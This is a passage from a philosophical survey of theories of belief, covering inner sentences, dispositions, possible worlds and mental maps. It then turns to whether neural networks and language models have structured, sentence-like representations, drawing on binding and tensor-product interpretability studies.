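Ada has never wondered whether 10,001 is greater than 10,000, but she seems to believe it already, before anyone asks. Dennett's example is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and Stalnaker's is that no aardvark weighs more than an aircraft carrier. Ada has infinitely many such beliefs, but her brain has room for only finitely many sentences.

Sententialists usually reply that Ada stores a limited number of core beliefs and has the rest only implicitly, because she is disposed to form the right sentence when the question comes up. She might store a sentence meaning that adding one to a number always gives a greater number. When someone asks about 10,001, she derives the answer so quickly that it feels like remembering.

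This is plausible, but it means that sententialists accept a dispositional account of most of what people believe. They also have to say how easy the derivation must be. If Ada implicitly believed everything that follows from her core beliefs, a few basic principles of arithmetic would commit her to believing theorems that mathematicians took centuries to prove. If she implicitly believes only what follows *obviously*, there is no sharp line between what she believes and what she doesn't. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that the solar system has eight planets presumably believes that it has fewer than nine, but it is unclear whether she also believes that it has fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number.

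Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, treat these as experimental questions. Inferring something normally takes longer than retrieving it from memory. If people have stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should judge the first more quickly. The test is imperfect, since retrieving a rarely used password can take longer than a trivial inference. But with suitable comparisons, reaction times could be evidence about what a person has stored.

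Even a perfect test would not settle how to use the word "believe". Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count only what is stored as literally believed, so Ada may not literally believe that 10,001 is greater than 10,000 until she thinks about it. They accept that their theory will often conflict with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs, and they prefer to follow the science. That is reasonable if, as Stich stresses, sententialism is not an account of what the word "believes" means.

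Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises a similar problem about what causes actions. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. The sentence that made her get up might mean that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer on the bottom shelf of the fridge door, or that the fridge contains at least three bottles of a certain brand. If such sentences can vary in nine ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates. Schwitzgebel thinks it is absurd that exactly one of them, or exactly 37, caused her to get up.

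A sententialist need not find this absurd. Cynthia may have stored a few sentences and be able to infer the others, and there could be a fact about which ones were active in her brain as she got up, even if nobody ever needs to know it. But if a scanner found only the sentence about the bottom shelf, it would still be true that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge. The ordinary explanation does not depend on which sentence is in her head, just as the report of Angus's belief about Edinburgh did not depend on whether he had a sentence or a map.

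### Thinkers without speech

Dogs and babies seem to have beliefs, though they can't talk. This is a problem for Harman's view that people think in the language they speak, and for Donald Davidson, who argued that only creatures that can communicate have beliefs. Stalnaker imagines Martians who each hatch long after their only parent has died and never meet another of their kind. They calculate, carry out experiments and form hypotheses about their world, but their memories are so good that they never write anything down. It is hard to deny that they have beliefs, or at least states very like beliefs.

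Stalnaker allows that his Martians might think in an inner language. The case therefore counts against the view that belief depends on speech, but not against Fodor's theory, because a Martian or a dog could be born with Mentalese. An objection to Fodor would require a creature that clearly had beliefs but had nothing like sentences inside it. Experiments such as those with Griffin the parrot might one day identify such a creature.

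Dispositionalists can say that a dog believes its owner is at the door because of how it runs, barks and wags its tail, whatever is going on in its brain. If only humans have an inner language, as Piccinini's reading of the evidence suggests, sententialists have to either deny that dogs have beliefs or admit that some beliefs are not sentences.

### What dispositions leave unexplained

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that dispositionalists gain this freedom by explaining too little. Fragility alone does not break a glass, since something also has to hit it. Likewise, Cynthia's disposition to go to the fridge does not get her off the couch without some event in her mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the best candidate for this event is the activation of a mental representation. They doubt that a purely neural description would work, because no single kind of brain state seems to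 correspond to a belief.

They also describe a 1956 experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Some had to make a pile of spades and clubs. Others had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, which are the same cards. The second group was slower and made more mistakes. This is easy to explain if their belief about the task contains two negations, because after recognising a spade they still have to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that only restates the result.

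In another experiment, participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, which made participants respond faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. We would expect this result if the mind automatically applied a rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also draw on social psychology. In a 1959 study, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose and then asked them to tell others that it had been fun. Those who received $1 for lying later said they had liked the task more than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that a dollar is too little to justify lying, and people who think of themselves as decent can avoid the conflict by coming to believe that the task was fun.

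Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply this to the worried mother, who in Schwitzgebel's story also loudly disapproves of a friend whose child smokes. They suggest that she has stored both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, in separate parts of her memory, and that she relieves the conflict by condemning her friend. This also answers Schwitzgebel's charge that sententialists cannot explain in-between cases, because a person can store conflicting sentences in different parts of memory, and a sentence can be easier or harder to retrieve.

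Some of this evidence supports inner representations but not sentences in particular. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge that beliefs could be relations to representations that are not language-like. The Festinger study, taken at face value, suggests that beliefs are inner states that can conflict and cause discomfort, but two incompatible maps might do the same. The experiments with cards and numbers bear more directly on whether the representations are language-like, because "non-" and "if" are hard to put on a map. But the participants had received their tasks in words, so Roskies and Allen's objection applies to these experiments too.

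Schwitzgebel can accept all of these results. He agrees that some mechanism underlies Cynthia's dispositions and that it may involve representations. He denies only that her belief *is* that mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain the central features of belief, including its role in reasoning, there is no good reason to exclude them from an account of what belief is.

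If belief is like water, whose nature chemists could discover, the success of explanations in terms of inner sentences would show what beliefs are. But belief may instead be like physical fitness. A person's heart, lungs and muscles explain why she is fit, but being fit is a matter of what she can do, and an athlete with an unusual heart would still be fit. In that case, the success of those explanations would show only how human beings manage to have beliefs. The experiments can't decide between the two, but people readily ascribe beliefs to dogs and Martians without any view about their insides, which suggests that the ordinary notion of belief is closer to fitness.

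In *Lack of Attitude* (2026), Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas reject both the view that beliefs are dispositions and the view that they are representations. They treat reports of belief as something like a scientist's models, idealised but necessary for people to understand one another.

### A sum that everybody believes

The card experiment raises a special difficulty for Stalnaker and Lewis. A card from a normal pack is a spade or a club in exactly the possibilities where it is neither a diamond nor a heart. The two instructions therefore divide the possibilities in the same way, but people respond to them differently. The difficulty is much worse with arithmetic.

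Suppose that Ada has to print programmes for a concert, one for each seat. She knows that all the seats in the hall are in 17 rows of 21, but she has not yet multiplied. Let *B* be the set of possible worlds that she has not ruled out. According to Stalnaker and Lewis, she believes something if and only if it is true in every world in *B*. This has some strange consequences:

- It is true in every possible world that 2 + 2 = 4, so it is true in every world in *B*, and Ada believes it.
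- It is also true in every possible world that 17 × 21 = 357. So Ada believes this too, before doing any multiplication. In fact it is the same belief as her belief that 2 + 2 = 4, since the set of worlds is the same.
- In every world in *B*, the hall has 17 rows of 21 seats, and in each of these worlds it has 357 seats. So Ada already believes that the hall has 357 seats.
- Now suppose she multiplies, makes a mistake and concludes that there are 347 seats. There is no possible world in which 17 rows of 21 make 347, so *B* is now empty. Everything is trivially true in every member of an empty set, so Ada believes everything, including that whales are fish.

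None of this fits Ada's case. Before she multiplies, she doesn't know how many programmes to order. After her mistake she orders 347, which leaves ten people at a full concert without a programme, but the mistake doesn't change her beliefs about whales.

Sententialists can easily explain the case by saying that Ada has stored a sentence about 17 rows of 21 seats but not yet one about 357 seats. Schwitzgebel can say that before she does the sum, she lacks the dispositions of someone who believes there are 357 seats, such as ordering 357 programmes. Dennett has a milder version of the problem, because he starts by assuming that the thinker is rational, and a perfectly rational thinker would not get the sum wrong. He has to lower his standard of rationality to fit Ada. Stalnaker and Lewis can't solve the problem just by lowering a standard, because it follows from their account of content.

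### Divided beliefs

One reply is that a person can have several belief states at once, each with its own set of possibilities and each guiding action on different occasions. Lewis reported that he once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railway were parallel, that one ran north–south, and that the other ran east–west. No possible world fits all three beliefs. But if he never used them all together, each of his belief states could fit some possible world, and he need not have believed every proposition.

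The same reply works for Ada's mistake. She has one belief state in which the hall has 17 rows of 21 seats, and another in which it has 347 seats. She uses the first when she shows people to their places and the second when she talks to the printer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that beliefs are divided, but they think that only separate stores of representations explain the division, and that talk of divided dispositions merely redescribes the inconsistency. This criticism is too harsh, since the hypothesis predicts that Ada's behaviour will be coherent within each setting. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the division falls where it does.

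Dividing Ada's beliefs into separate belief states is less help in explaining what she has not worked out. In one state she might believe that there are 17 rows, and in another that each row has 21 seats. Neither state would settle the total, and multiplying would consist in combining them. But Ada can easily think of 17 rows of 21 seats all at once, and when she does, every world she leaves open has 357 seats. Her ignorance of the arithmetic itself is even harder to explain. Each belief state consists of possible worlds, and 17 × 21 = 357 is true in all of them, so she would believe it in every state, however many she has.

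### Not knowing what a sentence says

Stalnaker's other reply is that people in such cases lack information about words or other representations. If someone accepts only one of two statements with the same content, he must not know what at least one of them means. This is clearly right about somebody who doesn't believe that a fortnight is fourteen days. He knows that fourteen days are fourteen days, but he doesn't know what "fortnight" means.

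Stalnaker extends this to arithmetic. On his view, there is only one necessary truth, and Ada believes it, but she doesn't know that the symbols "17 × 21 = 357" express it. This is ordinary ignorance, because people might have used those symbols differently. The symbols express a truth in some possible worlds and a falsehood in others, and Ada hasn't ruled out all the worlds in which they express a falsehood.

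Stalnaker supports the idea with a community of English speakers who count in eights. Their word "ten" stands for eight, and their "one hundred" stands for sixty-four. A child there says, "Twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred." In our terms, she says that 22 × 64 = 1,408. But it would be misleading to report that she believes this, since the calculation is obvious in her notation and would take most of us some work in ours. Stalnaker concludes that simple arithmetical beliefs are about both numbers and ways of representing them. He adds that people with different notations can share a belief if their notations are alike in structure, which is how the ancient Greeks could believe, as we do, that the square root of two is irrational.

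The example shows that notation affects what a person finds easy. But the reply has trouble explaining Ada's case, because she already knows what "17", "21", "×" and "=" mean, and how to read any numeral. "17 × 21 = 357" is true in every possible world in which the symbols have those meanings. So if Ada believes that they have those meanings, Stalnaker's account implies that she also believes that "17 × 21 = 357" is true, which leaves no gap in her knowledge.

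Stalnaker can respond by combining his two replies. Ada might know the rules for reading numerals in one belief state and the rules for multiplying in another, and combine them to do the calculation. She multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, then adds 17 to get 357. This is a fair description of calculating, and it no longer implies that she knows the answer before she starts. But her beliefs now have to be divided about as finely as the steps of the calculation, with separate pieces of information about particular symbols. This starts to look like the list of stored items Stalnaker hoped to avoid, though nothing so far requires the items to be sentences.

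Another option is to accept that a set of possible worlds captures only part of what it is to believe something. In *Coarse-grained meanings and impossible worlds*, Schwarz suggests that to believe something is to be related to a set of possible worlds *under the guise of a sentence*. The set determines which actions would make sense, and the believer is also disposed to assent to the sentence. "17 × 21 = 357" and "If it's raining, then it's raining" are true in the same possible worlds, but because they are different sentences, someone may assent to one and hesitate over the other.

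Wolfgang Schwarz prefers this to a popular alternative that adds impossible worlds, such as one where 17 × 21 is 347, until every sentence has its own set of worlds. He thinks these sets merely relabel the sentences. Someone could know that "il pleut" goes with all the sets of sentences that contain it and still not know whether to take an umbrella in Paris. Sets of possible worlds do connect the sentence with rain.

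Schwarz's guises are sentences that people are disposed to utter, so they need not be in anyone's head. But the solitary Martians utter nothing, and Stalnaker admits that they can still be ignorant of some mathematics. A Martian may have worked out that 17 is prime but not yet proved that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. It has no public symbols to be ignorant about, so both Stalnaker and Schwarz would need it to have an inner representation of the theorem that it does not yet recognise as true.

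## Whether structured thought requires sentences

The solitary Martian needs an inner representation of its unproved theorem, probably one with parts, but the parts need not be words. Maps also have parts, as do some patterns of activity in neural networks, though less obviously. Fodor's opponents have proposed both as alternatives to inner sentences.

### Thinking with maps

Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed this comparison into a rival to sententialism. In their view, a person's beliefs are more like one large map than a list of sentences. Suppose Ada has a mental map of her town with 20 landmarks. It shows the distance and direction between the landmarks in each of the 190 possible pairs, although no part of the map is reserved for any particular pair. When the library moves, she moves one symbol, and the map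 then shows the library's new position relative to the other 19 landmarks.

A sententialist can match this economy by supposing that Ada stores 20 sentences giving coordinates and derives the rest. But a list also differs from a map in that it divides into sentences, each with its own meaning. If Ada tears a paper map in half, she gets two smaller maps, and there is no smallest piece at which she would have to stop. There is also no definite number of claims in the whole map. This suits the case of Cynthia and the beer, because if her information about the fridge is map-like, nobody has to pick out one sentence from a billion as the one that made her get off the couch.

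Elisabeth Camp argues in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that maps have a kind of grammar of their own. The same church symbol can appear in many places, and its position affects what the map represents. Distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, whereas the order of words in a sentence need not resemble anything the sentence describes.

Logic is harder to represent on a map. Suppose Ada learns that the bakery is not on Mill Street. She could leave Mill Street blank, but a blank street might also mean that she doesn't know what is there. She could draw a bakery there and cross it out. That works, but the cross is an odd map symbol because it doesn't stand for anything located on Mill Street. It negates the bakery symbol, much as the word "not" negates a sentence.

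Suppose Ada learns that the bakery is either on Mill Street or on High Street. If she draws it in both places, her map shows two bakeries. She could keep two maps, one for each possibility, but with ten independent questions of this kind she would need 1,024. She would also have to treat them as alternative maps of one town rather than maps of different towns, and nothing drawn on them marks this difference. General claims are difficult too. A map can show a bin on every street it includes, but it doesn't show that there are no other streets. And if Ada knows only that somebody in town owns a parrot, she can't draw the parrot on her map without giving it a location she doesn't know.

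Camp accepts that ordinary maps are limited in these ways, but mapmakers can ease some of the limits by adding conventions. She also thinks a creature might never need the thoughts that maps can't easily express. An animal that keeps track of food, rivals and places to hide has little use for "every". Adult humans do need such thoughts, and the people who sorted cards into non-diamonds and non-hearts were apparently slowed by having to handle two negations. So maps are unlikely to be the only format in a mind that uses "if" and "or".

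### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to those from stronger links, and passes on a result. Training changes the strengths of the links. The activation at a given point in a network is just a list of numbers, which looks like neither a sentence nor a map. In the 1980s many cognitive scientists hoped that such networks would replace inner symbols as a model of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in 1988 with a dilemma:

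1. Human thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Either a network has representations whose parts can change places, and processes that respond to how the parts are arranged, or it does not.
3. If it does not, the network leaves systematicity unexplained. One unit could represent that John loves Mary and another that Mary loves John, and there would be no reason for a network with the first unit to have the second.
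4. If it does, the network implements an inner language. It is then related to the theory of thought as a microchip is to a program.
5. So neural networks either fail to explain thought or offer no alternative to an inner language.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) says that critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn have mostly replied that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two claimed, or that people are less so. Neither reply fully answers the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that some network handles two related sentences, because they want to know why a thinker who can think one of the corresponding thoughts can nearly always think the other. An engineer could just as easily build a network that handles only one of the sentences.

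Kenneth Aizawa and others have pointed out that this also applies to inner languages. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". Inner sentences explain systematicity only if the grammar treats the two names alike. So both sides need to explain why thinkers end up with a general mechanism, and the explanation could be evolution or learning.

The other half of the dilemma assumes that any network with recombinable parts has sentences in Fodor's sense. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to show that this assumption is false.

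### Binding names to roles

Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 0) and Mary by (0, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add the two lists, which gives (1, 1). But the sum is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, so it records who is involved but not who loves whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network needs a way to bind each person to a role.

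Smolensky's solution, which he first presented in 1987, is to give the roles numbers as well. Let the agent, who does the loving, be (1, 0), and let the patient, who is loved, be (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, multiply each number in the name by each number in the role, and write the results in a grid with one row for each number in the name and one column for each number in the role. Mathematicians call this an outer product. Then add the grids:

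- For "John loves Mary", John as agent is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and Mary as patient is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The sum is [[1, 0], [0, 1]].
- For "Mary loves John", Mary as agent is [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and John as patient is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The sum is [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The two thoughts now have different representations. The verb is the same in both and would need a third role, which this example leaves out. To find the agent, the network multiplies each row by the numbers for the agent role and adds up the results. In the first grid, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is John. In the second grid, the same procedure gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Multiplying by the role's own numbers works here because the two roles don't overlap, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If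 the patient were (1, 1) instead, the roles would overlap, and the network would have to multiply by (1, −1) to recover the agent. Suitable numbers always exist unless one role's numbers can be made by scaling and adding those of the others. For example, if the agent and the patient were both (1, 0), the two thoughts would again have the same representation.

A network that binds names to roles in this way can represent any name in any role, including new combinations. Smolensky calls the result a tensor product representation. It has recombinable parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but they are not laid out like words on a page.

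### Are the parts really there?

In the grids above, John can still be located because the top row is reserved for him, but that is only because of the numbers chosen. Let John and the agent role both be (1, 1), and let Mary and the patient role both be (1, −1). Then "John loves Mary" is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and "Mary loves John" is [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The same procedure still recovers the agent, with a final step of dividing by two, but no number in either grid represents John alone. In the top right corner of the first grid, for example, John as agent contributes 1 and Mary as patient contributes −1, so the network has only their sum, 0.

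Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin based an objection on this in 1990. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John", and the written word can then have effects of its own, for example on a machine that searches for names. Fodor's account of inner sentences likewise requires that a thinker who has the whole sentence also has its parts. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that in a tensor product the parts are not present when the whole is, so they cannot cause anything.

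But a network can operate on the structure without first extracting its parts. In the last example, changing the sign of each number in the right-hand column turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same operation exchanges agent and patient for any pair of names. Each step is ordinary arithmetic on single numbers, but we can best explain why the result represents Mary as the lover in terms of names and roles.

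If the wind pushes a boat east while the current carries it north, the boat travels north-east. No stretch of the journey is due to the wind alone, but the wind is still one of its causes, because the boat heads north when the wind drops. Similarly, an experimenter could subtract the contribution representing John as agent from a network's activation, add the one representing Mary as agent, and see whether the network goes on as if Mary were the agent. If it does, John's contribution was making a difference.

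This would not satisfy Fodor, whose definition requires the parts to be literally present. But if a network passes the test, it is systematic because of its structure and still has no sentences of Fodor's kind. The second half of the dilemma then fails. In 1990 this answer was only a proposal. Smolensky had shown how to design a network that binds names to roles, but no one yet knew whether networks would learn to do so by themselves.

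### How language models keep things together

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers and compute an activation for each token at each layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's activation to another's.

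A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to track which colour goes with which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models do this by intervening on the activations of models from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. In every sufficiently large model, they found what they call binding IDs, extra components that the model attaches to the activations of things and their attributes. The model attaches one binding ID to "green" and "square" and a different one to "blue" and "circle".

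Tickets keep colours with shapes but don't by themselves let a model follow a chain of connections, which programs often require. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of 17 lines. Each line but the last gives a letter a value, which is either a digit or another letter, and the last line asks for the value of one letter. A program might contain these lines, scattered among others that have nothing to do with the question:

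- b = 8
- q = b
- z = q

If the last line is a query for z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. Programs required between one and four steps. The network had no part designed specifically to store the values of variables.

The network learned in stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned to favour digits in the first two lines, where the longer chains often begin. Much later in training, it reached over 99.9 per cent on programs it had not seen.

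To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues ran the network on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied an activation from one run into the same place in the other. If the answer changed to the first run's digit, that activation must have been carrying the value. This let them follow an 8 through the layers from the line "b = 8" to "q = b", then to "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network was reusing a procedure.

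The network still used its old shortcut, though. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, it often sent the digit straight to the end of the program. It had built the general procedure on top of the shortcut, and used the procedure when the shortcut would have failed. So the network does bind variables, but its nearly perfect score doesn't show that it reaches many of its answers by the shortcut. The network was also very small and was trained on a single task, with 450,000 programs and chains of at most four steps.

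### Tensor products inside language models

In August 2026, a group that included Smolensky reported the test that his proposal had lacked. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) guess which items and roles a network might be using, then search for numbers for each item and role that make a tensor product match the network's activations as closely as possible. The formula can also stretch, rotate and shift the whole grid, since none of these changes destroys the structure. Finally, they replace the network's activations with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

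They first tried this on small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The networks did their task almost perfectly with the substitute activations when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list. They did badly when every letter had the same role, which amounts to adding up the letters as in the (1, 1) example. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than positions, even though they gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21, so the success did not come just from having more numbers to adjust.

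The main experiments used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It had to do sums, draw conclusions from syllogisms, work out what short programs return, and transform sentences, for example from active to passive. McCoy and colleagues replaced its activations at all 25 layers for the part of the text that varied from problem to problem. On each of the six tasks, its average accuracy with the substitutes was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy.

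They also intervened on the model to test whether a constituent such as John makes a difference to its output. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. When they subtracted the representation of 3 in its role and added that of 8 in the same role, the model should have answered −34, and interventions of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In another test, the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists. When the model then put the sentence into the present tense, it wrote about polite economists. Interventions of this type succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of intervention was 90.3 per cent.

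McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has one unanalysable symbol for John as agent and another for John as patient, which would put it on the first side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. They left certain combinations out when fitting their formula. For instance, they might fit it to lists with C in the first and second positions, but never in the third. If the model had a separate symbol for each combination, the formula could not predict the missing ones. In one example with three missing combinations, guessing would be right at most one time in six. The formula did substantially better than guessing for GPT-OSS in every task except arithmetic.

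So Fodor and McLaughlin's parts do make a difference, at least in these tasks. But this is not yet evidence for *sentences*, because a map can also be described as a set of items in roles, with landmarks as the items and places as the roles, and a tensor product could encode it just as well. The case for sentences depends on which roles the model uses, and the results on that are mixed. At the full stop after a complicated sentence, where the activation has to carry information about the whole sentence, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar. But when GPT-OSS was transforming sentences, grammatical roles did better, and interventions that followed word order but not grammar mostly failed.

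The models were also reading sentences, so we would expect them to keep track of grammar. The philosopher Colin Klein distinguishes representing structure from having structured representations. A botanist can represent the shape of a tree without having a tree-shaped thought. The interventions make this distinction less of a concern because they edit parts of the models' activations, not just the information a reader can extract from them. But the researchers supplied the roles, used simple problems that followed set patterns, and do not claim to know how the models produce activations with this structure.

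Many experiments have found that networks are bad at handling familiar items in new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe one in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may learn structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint would still hold. The network's thoughts would have parts, but having one thought would not guarantee that it could have another with the same parts rearranged.

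### The view that language models only associate

Some philosophers think that language models have nothing like an inner language. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if these models think at all, they probably think only by association. When someone hears "Paris" and thinks of France, the first thought brings up the second without any rule. On one account they consider, inference instead depends on the structure of the thoughts, so models without sentence-like representations couldn't infer in this sense. As evidence that models lack such representations, they say that transformers apparently do not use variable binding.

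In February 2022, Gröndahl and Asokan (2022) reported tests on BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers, in *Do Transformers use variable binding?* They withdrew the paper the following month because of a mistake in the code. A new version appeared in March 2023 with a third author, a different model and a new title, *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022). The new version says that whether transformers have variable binding remains an open question.

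The new experiments used T5, a model from 2020. In one, T5 was trained to recognise palindromes, but all the palindromes it saw used one set of letters and all the other strings used another. It could therefore get every training example right from the letters alone, ignoring their order. When the two sets of letters were swapped, it was wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. When one in ten of the training examples broke the pattern, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. In another task, T5 had to say whether any letter occurred twice, and it still failed when some training examples broke the pattern. It did far better at writing out a string forwards or backwards, getting about three-quarters right even when no training example broke the pattern.

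T5's failure on the palindrome test doesn't show that it couldn't learn the rule, because two rules fitted its training examples and it learned the easier one. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also warn that success at a task doesn't show that a model has internalised the rule describing it, unless the model could not have succeeded otherwise. Test scores alone rarely show that, and they thought the question would probably require an analysis of the model's inner workings. Feng and Steinhardt, and later Wu and colleagues, did such analyses and found binding. The claim in *How LLMs Might Think* is therefore out of date as a claim about transformers in general.

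Gottlieb and colleagues do not rest their main argument on it, however. That argument is about how people can change a model's transitions from one thought to another:

1. Suppose a transition can be altered directly only in the ways that alter associations, and never by giving reasons. Then it is probably an association.
2. Training is the only direct way to alter a language model's transitions, and it works as conditioning does.
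3. So if language models think, they probably only associate.

A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell will stop salivating if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to further training on text. A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough training on text in which something else follows "sleep". Training on human ratings is more like teaching the dog with rewards and punishments. Turning up the setting that makes a model's answers more random is indirect, because it doesn't target any particular transition from one word to the next.

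One objection is that people can give a model reasons by talking to it. If a model says that Baltimore is in Texas, a user can explain why it isn't, and the model may change its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that acting for a reason requires believing it. They argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in the strengths of its links, which stay fixed during a conversation, so the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it.

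This is the weakest part of the argument. Someone with severe amnesia may forget every conversation soon after it ends, but a friend can still argue her out of an opinion while they talk. She draws conclusions from what the friend says, even if none of it becomes a lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model could make such judgements in its activations, which do change during a conversation.

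The first premise is doubtful too. Wu and colleagues' network acquired all its abilities through gradual changes to its links, the kind of training that is supposed to resemble conditioning. But it learned a procedure for following chains of letters, whatever the letters and digits were. Even if this is not thinking, it shows that how a system learned a transition may reveal little about what kind of transition it is.

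### Implementing an inner language or replacing it

If some networks do have structured representations, they may either implement an inner language or replace it with something else. The difference is easier to see in simpler machines. A pocket calculator and a slide rule can both multiply 17 by 21. The calculator works on digits, while the slide rule adds two lengths and the user reads the answer off a scale. The answers often agree, but the two methods are prone to different kinds of mistakes. A slide rule is likely to be slightly out, giving 356 or 358. Someone who works digit by digit is more likely to get a single digit wrong, and if it is the tens digit, the answer could be 347.

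A network implements an inner language if its states correspond to inner sentences and the rules for those sentences are enough to predict what it will do next, apart from breakdowns. It replaces the language if there is no such correspondence, or if the correspondence is rough and the exceptions follow a pattern that only facts about the network can explain.

McCoy and colleagues think that language models fall in between. On their view, which they call limitivism, a network approaches a symbol system without quite becoming one. They point out that their interventions worked only about 90 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence, since the failures could be due to flaws in their formula. A more interesting result comes from a separate network, which they trained to read GPT-OSS's activation at a full stop and write out the sentence before it. With the real activations from the middle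 layer, it got 71 per cent of complicated sentences exactly right. With activations from the formula, which it had never seen in training, it got 96 per cent. Apparently the real activations have the structure in a slightly blurred form, and the formula sharpens it. But this only shows what another network can use, and GPT-OSS itself may use the blur as well as the structure.

Another approach is to compare how language models and people learn and what mistakes they make. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a written version of the "wudsy" task, in which people learn an invented word from examples. The models matched human learners at least as well as programs that start with symbols for "and", "or" and "not", but seemed to infer different rules from those programs. Loo and colleagues conclude that the models are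 unlikely to be merely implementing the same inner language as the programs. That is reasonable, but the models could be implementing a different one, with other basic symbols. Loo and colleagues allow for this, and also for something less like logic, such as an "or" that works only with some subjects.

Finding reasoning that depends on subject matter would not settle whether a system uses formal rules, even though a rule for "or" should work equally well for whales and for coffee. Language models reason less reliably when the facts they know conflict with the logic. Griffiths and colleagues note that people do too, and take this as a reason to think that networks describe how human minds work, while symbols describe the problems those minds have to solve. A follower of Fodor will say that people have the right rules and that something else interferes, as tiredness interferes with arithmetic.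 A better test would be to find whatever functions as "or" inside a network, alter it, and see whether the effect is the same for every subject, including unfamiliar ones. The experiments on missing combinations are a step toward this test, but they concern names, numbers and positions more than logical words.

David Chalmers makes a related distinction between having sentence-like representations and computing with them. A network whose operations all act on single numbers might have such representations without computing with them. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that inner sentences would do anything in such a network. The operation that swaps agent and patient by changing signs suggests that they would, because it works the same way for every pair of names even though it never operates on a name.

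A sententialist can accept networks that implement an inner language, since something in the brain has to implement it. Networks that only approximate one are harder to reconcile with the view. A slide rule may be set somewhere between 356 and 357, and there may be no fact about exactly which number it is set to. If Ada's brain works like that, there may sometimes be no fact about which sentence is in her belief box.

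## Having an inner sentence and what it means: the two-step theory

In "Mental Representation" (1978), Hartry Field treated a belief as made up of two separate facts, one about which sentence is in the person's belief box and one about what that sentence means. Suppose the sentence in Ada's belief box is a pattern of activity in her brain. A neuroscientist could record the pattern's form without learning that it had anything to do with whales. Ada believes that whales are mammals only if the pattern also means that whales are mammals.

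### Field's formula

According to Field, x believes that p if and only if there is a sentence S such that:

1. x believes* S, and
2. S means that p for x.

The starred verb is a technical term for having a sentence in the belief box. The formula includes "for x" because the same pattern of activity might mean something else in Ben's brain. Any English sentence can replace "p", so the formula covers every belief Ada might have.

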